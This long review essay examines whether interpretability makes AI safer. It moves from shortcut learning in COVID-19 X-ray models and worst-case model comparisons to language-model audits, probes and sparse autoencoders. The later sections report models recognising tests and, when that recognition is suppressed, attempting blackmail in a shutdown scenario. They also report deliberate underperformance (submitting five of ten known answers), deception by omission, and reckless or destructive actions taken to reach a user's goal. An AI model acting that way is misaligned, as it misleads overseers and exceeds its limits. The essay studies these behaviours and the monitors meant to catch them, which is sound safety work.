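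Since some saliency maps fail randomisation tests, the best evidence of what a network relies on comes from editing the pictures by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters marking left or right between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without it. For the X-ray without the disease, the log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a rise in predicted risk from about one in a million to about 50%. For the other X-ray, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a predicted risk of almost 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the first picture, and none did on the second. This shows that a network can rely heavily on the letters, but a test on two pictures doesn't measure how much of its overall accuracy comes from them.

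Testing at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, even at new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that predicts the disease from sex will do fairly well at both. Part of the remaining AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts.

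DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients, but their results support a weaker claim. Attribution suggested which edits to try, but the average image from each collection also shows the differences in lettering and borders, and calculating it doesn't require a network. Attribution maps mark locations, so they are also poorly suited to finding a shortcut that affects the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for such shortcuts in the data instead, by training detectors for particular image properties and checking whether each detector can tell X-rays with COVID-19 from those without. Sharpness and contrast both separated the two groups in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

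Better data probably improve safety more than better saliency maps do. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers recommend that every hospital in a study contribute X-rays both with and without the disease. The near-perfect scores of 2020 were probably never realistic. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the model's own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets, but the model detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases at the chosen threshold. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (2021), which covered 12 American hospitals, reports an AUC of about 0.70 for another model in live use.

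X-ray models had this problem before the pandemic and still have it. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a network that learned to detect pneumonia from the pooled images of two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on pooled test images but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two systems separately, probably because pneumonia was more common in one system, so recognising the hospital helped predict it. At a third system, the AUC was 0.815. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that every type of network it tested performed significantly worse on outside data.

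Nobody has shown that the COVID-19 audit protected patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that it was "safe to assume" these models were rarely, if ever, used clinically. Shortcuts may be one reason, since *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names them as a major cause of the lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic.

### Calculating the worst case

An audit of existing pictures says little about an unusual input that nobody has collected yet. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose calculating how far a model can depart from a reference model that people already consider safe. The reference might be a credit score that lenders have used for decades, a small decision tree that engineers have checked, or the approved version of a medical device whose maker wants to release an update. The maximum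 deviation is

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

where f is the new model, f₀ is the reference, and D measures the difference between their outputs. C is the set of all inputs that the model might conceivably receive, however unlikely they are. For example, it should include a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, because severe hypothermia is rare but possible.

This calculation is easy if both models are additive and D compares their log odds. The difference between the models is then also a sum,

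f(x) − f₀(x) = Σ [fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀ⱼ(xⱼ)],

in which each term depends on one feature. To get the largest total, one finds the largest value of each term separately and adds them up.

Suppose the models have the same baseline and two features, age and blood pressure. Over all allowed ages, the new model's age term differs from the reference's by −0.1 to 0.4. Over all allowed blood pressures, the other term differs by −0.2 to 0.3. The total difference then lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so the maximum deviation is 0.7. A patient with a risk of 10% under the reference model has log odds of −2.197, and the new model can raise this to at most

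−2.197 + 0.7 = −1.497, or a risk of 18.3%.

In the other direction, it can lower the patient's risk to 7.6% at most.

For ten features with 20 possible values each, the additive form leaves only 200 values to look up (10 × 20), rather than about ten trillion combinations (20¹⁰).

The result is exact only if the features can vary independently. If the age and blood pressure with the largest differences never occur together, no patient will reach 0.7, though 0.7 is still a valid upper limit. Models with pair terms have a similar problem, because age then appears in several terms and the age that maximises one may not maximise the others.

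Two single decision trees are just as manageable. Each leaf of a tree gives the same prediction to everyone who lands in it, so trees with 20 and 15 leaves need at most 300 comparisons. A forest of 100 trees with 20 leaves each has 20¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, though most are impossible because their leaves contradict one another. Wei and colleagues therefore use a search that tracks the largest deviation found so far and an upper limit on what it could still find. The true maximum lies between them, so engineers can stop the search at any time and still have a guaranteed limit, which can be useful even for a forest too complex for anyone to read. On a dataset about people's incomes, the upper limit fell as the forest grew, perhaps because averaging more trees makes predictions smoother.

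Neural networks are harder to compare because most verification methods examine one network at a time, and only for small changes to one input rather than all possible inputs. Wei and colleagues leave this problem to future research. An engineer can try many inputs and record the largest deviation, but a larger one may exist. Wei and colleagues prove that such a search has a better guarantee if the models are smooth within a few known regions, as readable models often are. Even then, with ten features and ordinary smoothness, it takes about 4,000 times as many trials to halve the guaranteed limit on the gap between the largest deviation found and the true largest.

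The inputs that produce the largest deviation are often more useful than its size. Wei and colleagues compared an EBM, Microsoft's additive model, with a decision tree on the income data. Searching for the largest deviation led them to an odd dip in the EBM's graph for capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip may be an artefact.

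They also compared the tree and the EBM on American mortgage data. When an applicant's debt payments were above 52% of income, the tree predicted a low chance of approval, but the EBM could predict a much higher one if the applicant had requested preapproval. A lending expert might well agree with the tree's prediction. For another group of applicants, the tree always predicted a 65.2% chance of approval, while the EBM sensibly varied its prediction with income and debt. The large deviation in that group reflected a weakness in the tree, which was the reference model.

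Control engineers have also built models that combine a formula that experts have verified with a more flexible component, and limit how far that component can move the output from the formula's result.

Any such guarantee depends on the reference being safe, which somebody still has to establish through trials, long use or expert review. If both models learned the asthma pattern from the same records, their asthma terms will hardly differ, and the calculation will not reveal the error. Correcting the error in the new model would make the deviation larger. Deviations can also accumulate if a company compares each version only with the previous one. If it allows a deviation of 0.1 in log odds each time, ten updates can add up to 1.0, enough to raise a 10% risk to 23%.

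### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A model that passes these checks will still make mistakes, and developers often hope that the person who sees the prediction will notice them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people do so. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

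All participants who had a model saw the same apartments and nearly the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which had two or eight features, and the others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

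The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd layout, and two results support this. People who saw the formula corrected mistakes better when they had to make their own estimate first. When people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

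These participants were online workers paid a flat fee, and doctors might take more care. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They worked at hospitals in 13 states and saw a series of six AI predictions, according to a summary from an American health agency, AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, reports that the clinicians diagnosed about 73% of cases correctly on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heatmap of the X-ray.

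Jabbour and colleagues also trained some models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heatmaps did not help the clinicians regain accuracy, even when they highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density.

Similar maps helped DeGrave and colleagues, who were looking for a fault, examined many images, and edited some of them to test their suspicions. A clinician with one patient sees only one map, and a bright patch over the bones does not show that the model used them to estimate the patient's age. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to work well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

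Even specialists find wrong advice hard to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A hospital probably would not tolerate that error rate, so the figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

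Explanations sometimes help. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance with explanations. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse. The type of explanation may matter. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, heatmaps have mixed results, while similar past cases, or pictures of how a scan would have to change to alter the diagnosis, do better. In one study, radiologists were more accurate when they saw similar cases, but the study had only 16 participants. The largest study the review cites in favour of this approach had 118 participants, but the reported gains were in trust and satisfaction, which don't prove that decisions improved.

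*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the clearest recent success. On logic problems from an American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of expert explanations. These explanations may have worked better than heatmaps largely because a reader can check each step of an argument against the text of the problem, while a heatmap gives a doctor nothing comparable to check.

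Other recent experiments are less encouraging. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong and gave a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced users. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who judged claims with the help of an AI system rated the explanations as helpful, but the explanations did not change how often they accepted wrong advice.

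In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations therefore made people more willing to agree with the advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. If the advice is right 80% of the time, explanations would lead to about three more correct decisions in every hundred (0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3 = 3.3). That gain is worth having, but people still failed to correct more than 60% of the wrong advice.

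### Should explanations be required?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations are a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap may mark the part of a lung where a doctor would expect pneumonia, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to fluid, the outline of the heart or a texture with no medical meaning. The doctor then assumes whichever reason seems sensible. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommended thorough testing, including at outside hospitals, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

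One reply is that even tests at outside hospitals can miss shortcuts. Another is that doctors may defer to a model they can't question, especially when they are short of time. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports this concern among several authors. The experiments above give little reason to think that explanations prevent such deference. Rudin's answer would be to use a model that is readable by design. This works for people who inspect the model before release, as when doctors noticed the asthma pattern. It does less for people who use the model afterwards. The apartment formula, for example, was readable but still made a large mistake harder to correct.

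On this evidence, Ghassemi and colleagues were largely right to object to using heatmaps at the bedside. Their objection is much weaker for audits, where specialists have time to examine many cases and test their suspicions.

European law nevertheless requires some explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. The article does not require a readable model or any particular method of explanation.

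Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include credit scoring and hiring. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because the annex lists it, so many patients will not have this right.

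The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An explanation under Article 86 comes after the decision, so it can help someone contest a refused loan but can't prevent the refusal. A bank could give the applicant an exact account of the score if its model is additive, but only an approximate one if the model is opaque. The instructions under Article 13 are probably more useful for preventing harm, because a hospital can learn from them that nobody has tested the model on patients or scanners like its own.

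## Does reading their internals make large language models safer?

Large language models are harder to check than models that predict a single outcome. A hospital that predicts deaths from pneumonia can compare its predictions with what happened. A language model may both summarise a contract and rewrite a company's software, and for much of that work nobody has a list of right answers. Developers also have no trusted reference model to compare against, and they can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 pieces.

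Developers also worry that a model may have dangerous knowledge, or an unintended aim acquired in training, that its outputs may not reveal. Suppose a model behaves well whenever the input looks like a test and badly 1% of the time otherwise. If all the developers' inputs look like tests, they will measure a failure rate of zero, however many tests they run. Someone who could read the model's internal activity might notice the problem.

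### Amodei's argument for urgency

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that language models are grown more than built. Developers choose the training method but not the mechanisms it produces, so they can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Questioning a model helps little in detecting deception, because a deceptive model would also answer deceptively. Not understanding the mechanisms also makes it hard to convince sceptics of the risks. As of April 2025, Amodei knew of no solid evidence that models deceive people or seek power in real use, which left only theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

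Amodei wants a test like a medical scan, which would find a wide range of problems before release and show whether further training had fixed them. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But in the same essay, Amodei bets only that such a scan will exist within five to ten years, while extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his estimates the scan may well come too late, so he calls for more research and for export controls to buy time. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, about 3% of the billion concepts he thinks even a small model may contain.

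This is one developer's position, and Anthropic has a stake in it, since Amodei writes that the company will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. His premise that tests of behaviour are not enough is sound, but it doesn't establish that reading a model's internals will catch what those tests miss. He concedes that the research had not yet shown its practical value. He advised governments to make companies disclose their safety practices but not to require scans, because nobody could yet say what such a law should include.

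### Audits with a known answer

Amodei's main example of practical use is a blind exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. A "red team" deliberately trained a language model to have a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several "blue teams" then had to find the fault. According to Amodei, more than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

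The design is good because the organisers know the right answer. If every team had failed, the result would have shown that their methods miss at least one real fault. But Amodei does not compare the teams that used internal readings with teams that could only question the model, so his account doesn't establish how much the readings helped. To measure that, the organisers would need to give many teams equal time and only half of them access to the model's internals.

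*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, cites earlier work on models that researchers had trained to hide bad behaviour. Standard tests missed the behaviour, but other researchers could detect it from the models' internal activity. This shows that internal readings can reveal something that tests of behaviour miss. However, a fault that arises by accident may leave a less clear trace and be harder to find than a planted one.

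Software agents can run many more audits than people can, which makes comparisons easier. Anthropic researchers tried this with a new tool that turns internal activity into ordinary sentences, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works as follows:

1. A copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives the activity h from one point in the original model and writes a description of it.
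2. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activity ĥ.
3. Training rewards both copies for making ĥ as close to h as possible.

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor usually cannot restore it. But the training does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a code that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that in three Claude models the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, the descriptions included a user's occupation when the conversation gave enough information to infer it.

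Agents with this tool did better than the comparison methods on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is more direct evidence than the blind exercise because it compares investigations with and without the tool. The company that built the tool reported these results itself, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and versions for popular open models, so others can check.

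The benefit doesn't extend to every such tool. Barez and colleagues cite a study of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In that study, auditing agents that used the oracles did not clearly outperform agents that only studied the model's behaviour.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The most consistent finding from these tools is that models often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic applied its new tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. In one test, Claude learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave an ethical reason, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions of its internal activity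 included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that the model recognized the test more than 5% of the time, though in most of the 16 it almost never said so itself.

A plausible description can be wrong, so it matters more whether recognising a test changes what the model does. Anthropic checked this by suppressing the internal patterns associated with being tested and rerunning the tests. In Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to the system card as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

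In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published work on verbalizable representations, internal patterns that correspond to words a model could say but need not. They found these patterns with a method called the Jacobian lens. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. When they replaced "France" with "China", its answers about the capital, continent, language and currency changed to match.

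These swaps are good evidence that the labels are correct. Someone who had mislabelled the "France" pattern as, for example, "a place with good food" would not have predicted all four changes.

The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the blackmail test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared among its internal patterns as it processed the emails, before it produced any output. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. So its good behaviour in the test depended partly on signs that the situation was invented.

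Alternatively, the suppression may simply have damaged the model. Suppressing all verbalizable patterns does damage it. Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, but it called the language French and attributed a passage by García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Suppressing a few words is a much smaller change, but a fair comparison would suppress equally strong patterns unrelated to testing.

Developers can also check a model by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In research by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five answers, two of them deliberately wrong. Anyone who had seen only the submitted answers would have underestimated what the model could do.

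But written reasoning is useful only while it reflects what determines the output. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This is also self-reported, though a company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem. It makes other checks more urgent. Internal readings are an obvious candidate because they don't depend on what a model writes, but the urgency isn't evidence that they work.

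### System cards and release decisions

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic has included readings of its models' internals in its cards since at least November 2025, when it used them to follow up cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 had deceived people by leaving things out. A card's findings are the developer's own unless it names an outside evaluator.

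According to its 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules while carrying out a task. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card by hugobowne, says the model's internal activity during these episodes regularly contained signs of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning contained none. In June, Anthropic reported similar findings for Claude Mythos 5, which occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. The company interprets readings of the model's internal activity as showing that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

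A pattern for "forbidden" could be active because the instructions mention a prohibition, so its activity may not show that it influenced the model's action.

Suppressing the signs of a test raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, than in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved the problem before release, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondary source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June, reports that internal patterns largely separated tests from real use but had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

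The clearest changes in developers' decisions in 2026 had causes other than reading models' internals. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find exploitable flaws in nearly all major software, as Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*. In September, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which concerned what models had done.

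The estimate was still "low" later that month in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), supports its claims about the model's safety with an automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. It also mentions outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR. But METR (2026) examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and explicitly did not assess its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's involvement therefore does not independently support the findings about alignment.

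The influence of internal readings may be easier to see in training than in release decisions. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and used sparse autoencoder features to flag signs of deception or cheating, according to hugobowne's *Section 4b*. A company that notices a problem at this stage can change the training, so the problem may never reach a release decision. Interpretability researchers also took part in a 24-hour period of alignment testing that Anthropic introduced before its own staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent. Outsiders still lack a published case in which a reading changed a decision and later events showed that the change was right.

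The readings have at least made Anthropic more cautious about its own tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests, that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever a model doesn't write down, and that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe. Internal readings help with unwritten reasoning, but not necessarily with shared assumptions, because the tool that turns a model's activity into sentences is built from two copies of the model under examination.

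### Probes on live traffic

The most routine use of internal readings is monitoring conversations for dangerous requests. A probe, a small classifier that detects one property from a model's internal activity, needs very little computation. If a layer's activity consists of 8,000 numbers, the probe computes a weighted sum of them, which takes 8,000 multiplications. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each word piece it processes. Using a second model of that size as a monitor would double the computation, while the probe adds about one part in nine million.

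Accuracy is the harder part, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a probe catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A larger, more expensive classifier with the same error rates then examines only what the probe has flagged. For a million conversations, the numbers are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
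| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If the company blocked everything the probe flagged, more than 99% of the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong. With the second stage, about half of the people blocked would have done nothing wrong, and the second classifier, which takes more compute, would run on only 1% of the traffic. The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. If both tend to flag the same harmless conversations, such as questions from chemistry students, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms.

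In January 2026, Anthropic described its own system of this kind, which combines probes with separate classifiers and examines suspicious exchanges more closely. The company reports that the system needed about 40 times less computation than a single large classifier applied to every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of real traffic. That is 500 conversations in a million, and the number of false alarms is presumably lower because some of the refusals were correct. The number of harmful requests the system missed is harder to know, since nobody has a list of them. Google DeepMind, also reporting on its own system, said in the same month that it had put probes to similar use in its Gemini models, and that the probes needed varied training data to stay accurate under the distribution shifts that occur in real use.

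These probes may well be the best evidence that access to a model's internals makes it safer to deploy, but they are weaker evidence that understanding those internals does. An engineer can train a probe on examples labelled "harmful" and "harmless", measure its errors and use it without knowing what it responds to. It could rely on a shortcut, as the COVID-19 networks did, and only testing on different data would reveal this. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can detect a known type of misuse but not an aim that nobody has thought of.

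Barez and colleagues describe a more ambitious, hypothetical monitor that would follow how features activate one another and alert a person when the sequence looks dangerous. They name three obstacles: someone has to decide which of millions of features to watch, legitimate reasoning can look suspicious, and models may change in response to being monitored.

### The case against sparse autoencoders, and the reply

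Many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a few active features, would provide better monitors than simple probes. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the autoencoders were worse for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes on the model's raw activity were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Probes limited to a small number of autoencoder features did less well, especially on those new kinds of request.

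One likely reason is that an autoencoder does not reproduce the activity exactly. If h is the activity and ĥ is the version rebuilt from the features, then

h = ĥ + e,

where e is whatever the features left out. A probe on h can use all of it, but a probe on the features can't use e. Suppose that harmful intent shifts the activity by 1 along some direction, against random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ideal probe would then have an AUC of 0.92. If the features preserve only 70% of the shift and all of the random variation, the AUC falls to 0.84. DeepMind's results fit this explanation, because simple probes also did worse on the rebuilt activity than on the original.

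The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Later in 2025 it announced that it was turning to what it called pragmatic interpretability, which means starting from a specific safety problem, choosing a task that stands in for it, and using whatever method does best on that task. Barez and colleagues contrast this with ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete causal account of a model. They expect the ambitious approach to cope better with deceptive models, but so far it has succeeded mainly on small models. Training one of the ambitious approach's tools on a model with 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have, can take thousands of hours of processor time.

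Peng, Movva and colleagues replied to the negative results in June 2025. They argued that sparse autoencoders are poor at acting on known concepts but useful for discovering unknown ones. DeepMind's test involved a known concept, for which the team had labelled examples. The Alzheimer's classifier is an example of discovery, because autoencoder features led researchers to fragment length when they had expected methylation.

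Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built software agents that find and explain features, and tested them on Google's Gemma-2 models. When a user names a topic, one agent looks for features that are more active on prompts about that topic than on others, correcting for the number of features tested. A second agent proposes an explanation for a feature, writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not, and revises the explanation when the results don't match it. The agents found features that were more active on harmful prompts than on random ones. In a safety audit, the researchers used interventions to test whether these features were connected to the model's refusals.

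The evidence that revision improves the explanations is weaker than it looks. A revised explanation scored best for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and for 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original explanation was compared with up to four revisions. With four, a revision would score best 80% of the time even if all five explanations were equally good. A fairer test would compare the original with a single revision chosen in advance.

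The reply to DeepMind is mostly right about using autoencoders to discover features and probes to monitor them. If an autoencoder suggests that a model has learned to flatter users, for example, researchers can collect examples of flattery and train a simple probe to detect it. But discovering features does little for safety if they aren't real, and autoencoders trained from different starting weights often find different features. The reply also doesn't support the original hope that a list of features would reveal everything a model contains.

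### Does understanding add anything?

Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and conclude that the assumption is "largely untested". They want researchers to check whether other methods can do the same job just as well. Other methods can do so for several jobs. For example, written instructions often control a model's behaviour better than adding a direction to its internal activity. Such directions also tend to work less well on inputs that differ from the ones researchers used to find them.

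Methods that read a model's internals and methods that don't are more evenly matched at removing dangerous knowledge. One method that Barez and colleagues describe, PISCES, uses autoencoder features to find the weights associated with a topic and edits them. It reduced accuracy on the chosen topics to nearly the level of guessing, with less damage to other abilities than rival methods. But some of the knowledge may remain undetected. Another group left text about biological threats out of the training data. Its models, with 6.9 billion weights, still resisted acquiring the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on that material. Data filtering requires no understanding of the model's mechanisms, but it is expensive and can't help a model that has already been trained.

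The survey's main argument for examining a model's internals is that behavioural tests can reveal a failure without revealing its cause. If a safeguard fails on one prompt, developers can block that prompt, but they won't know which other prompts would produce the same failure. This is a good argument for using internals to diagnose failures, but diagnosis depends on finding the correct mechanism, which is difficult even in small networks. Barez and colleagues recount how one group explained how small networks learn a type of algebra, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete, and a third found that both explanations were incomplete.

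They consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk. Suppose a company searches a model for a mechanism that produces deception, covers 30% of the model's computations, and finds nothing. Barez and colleagues want the company to report exactly what it searched instead of announcing that no such mechanism exists. The difference is large. If the company thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of such a mechanism, equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the search would certainly have found it in the part covered, the chance is now

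(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%.
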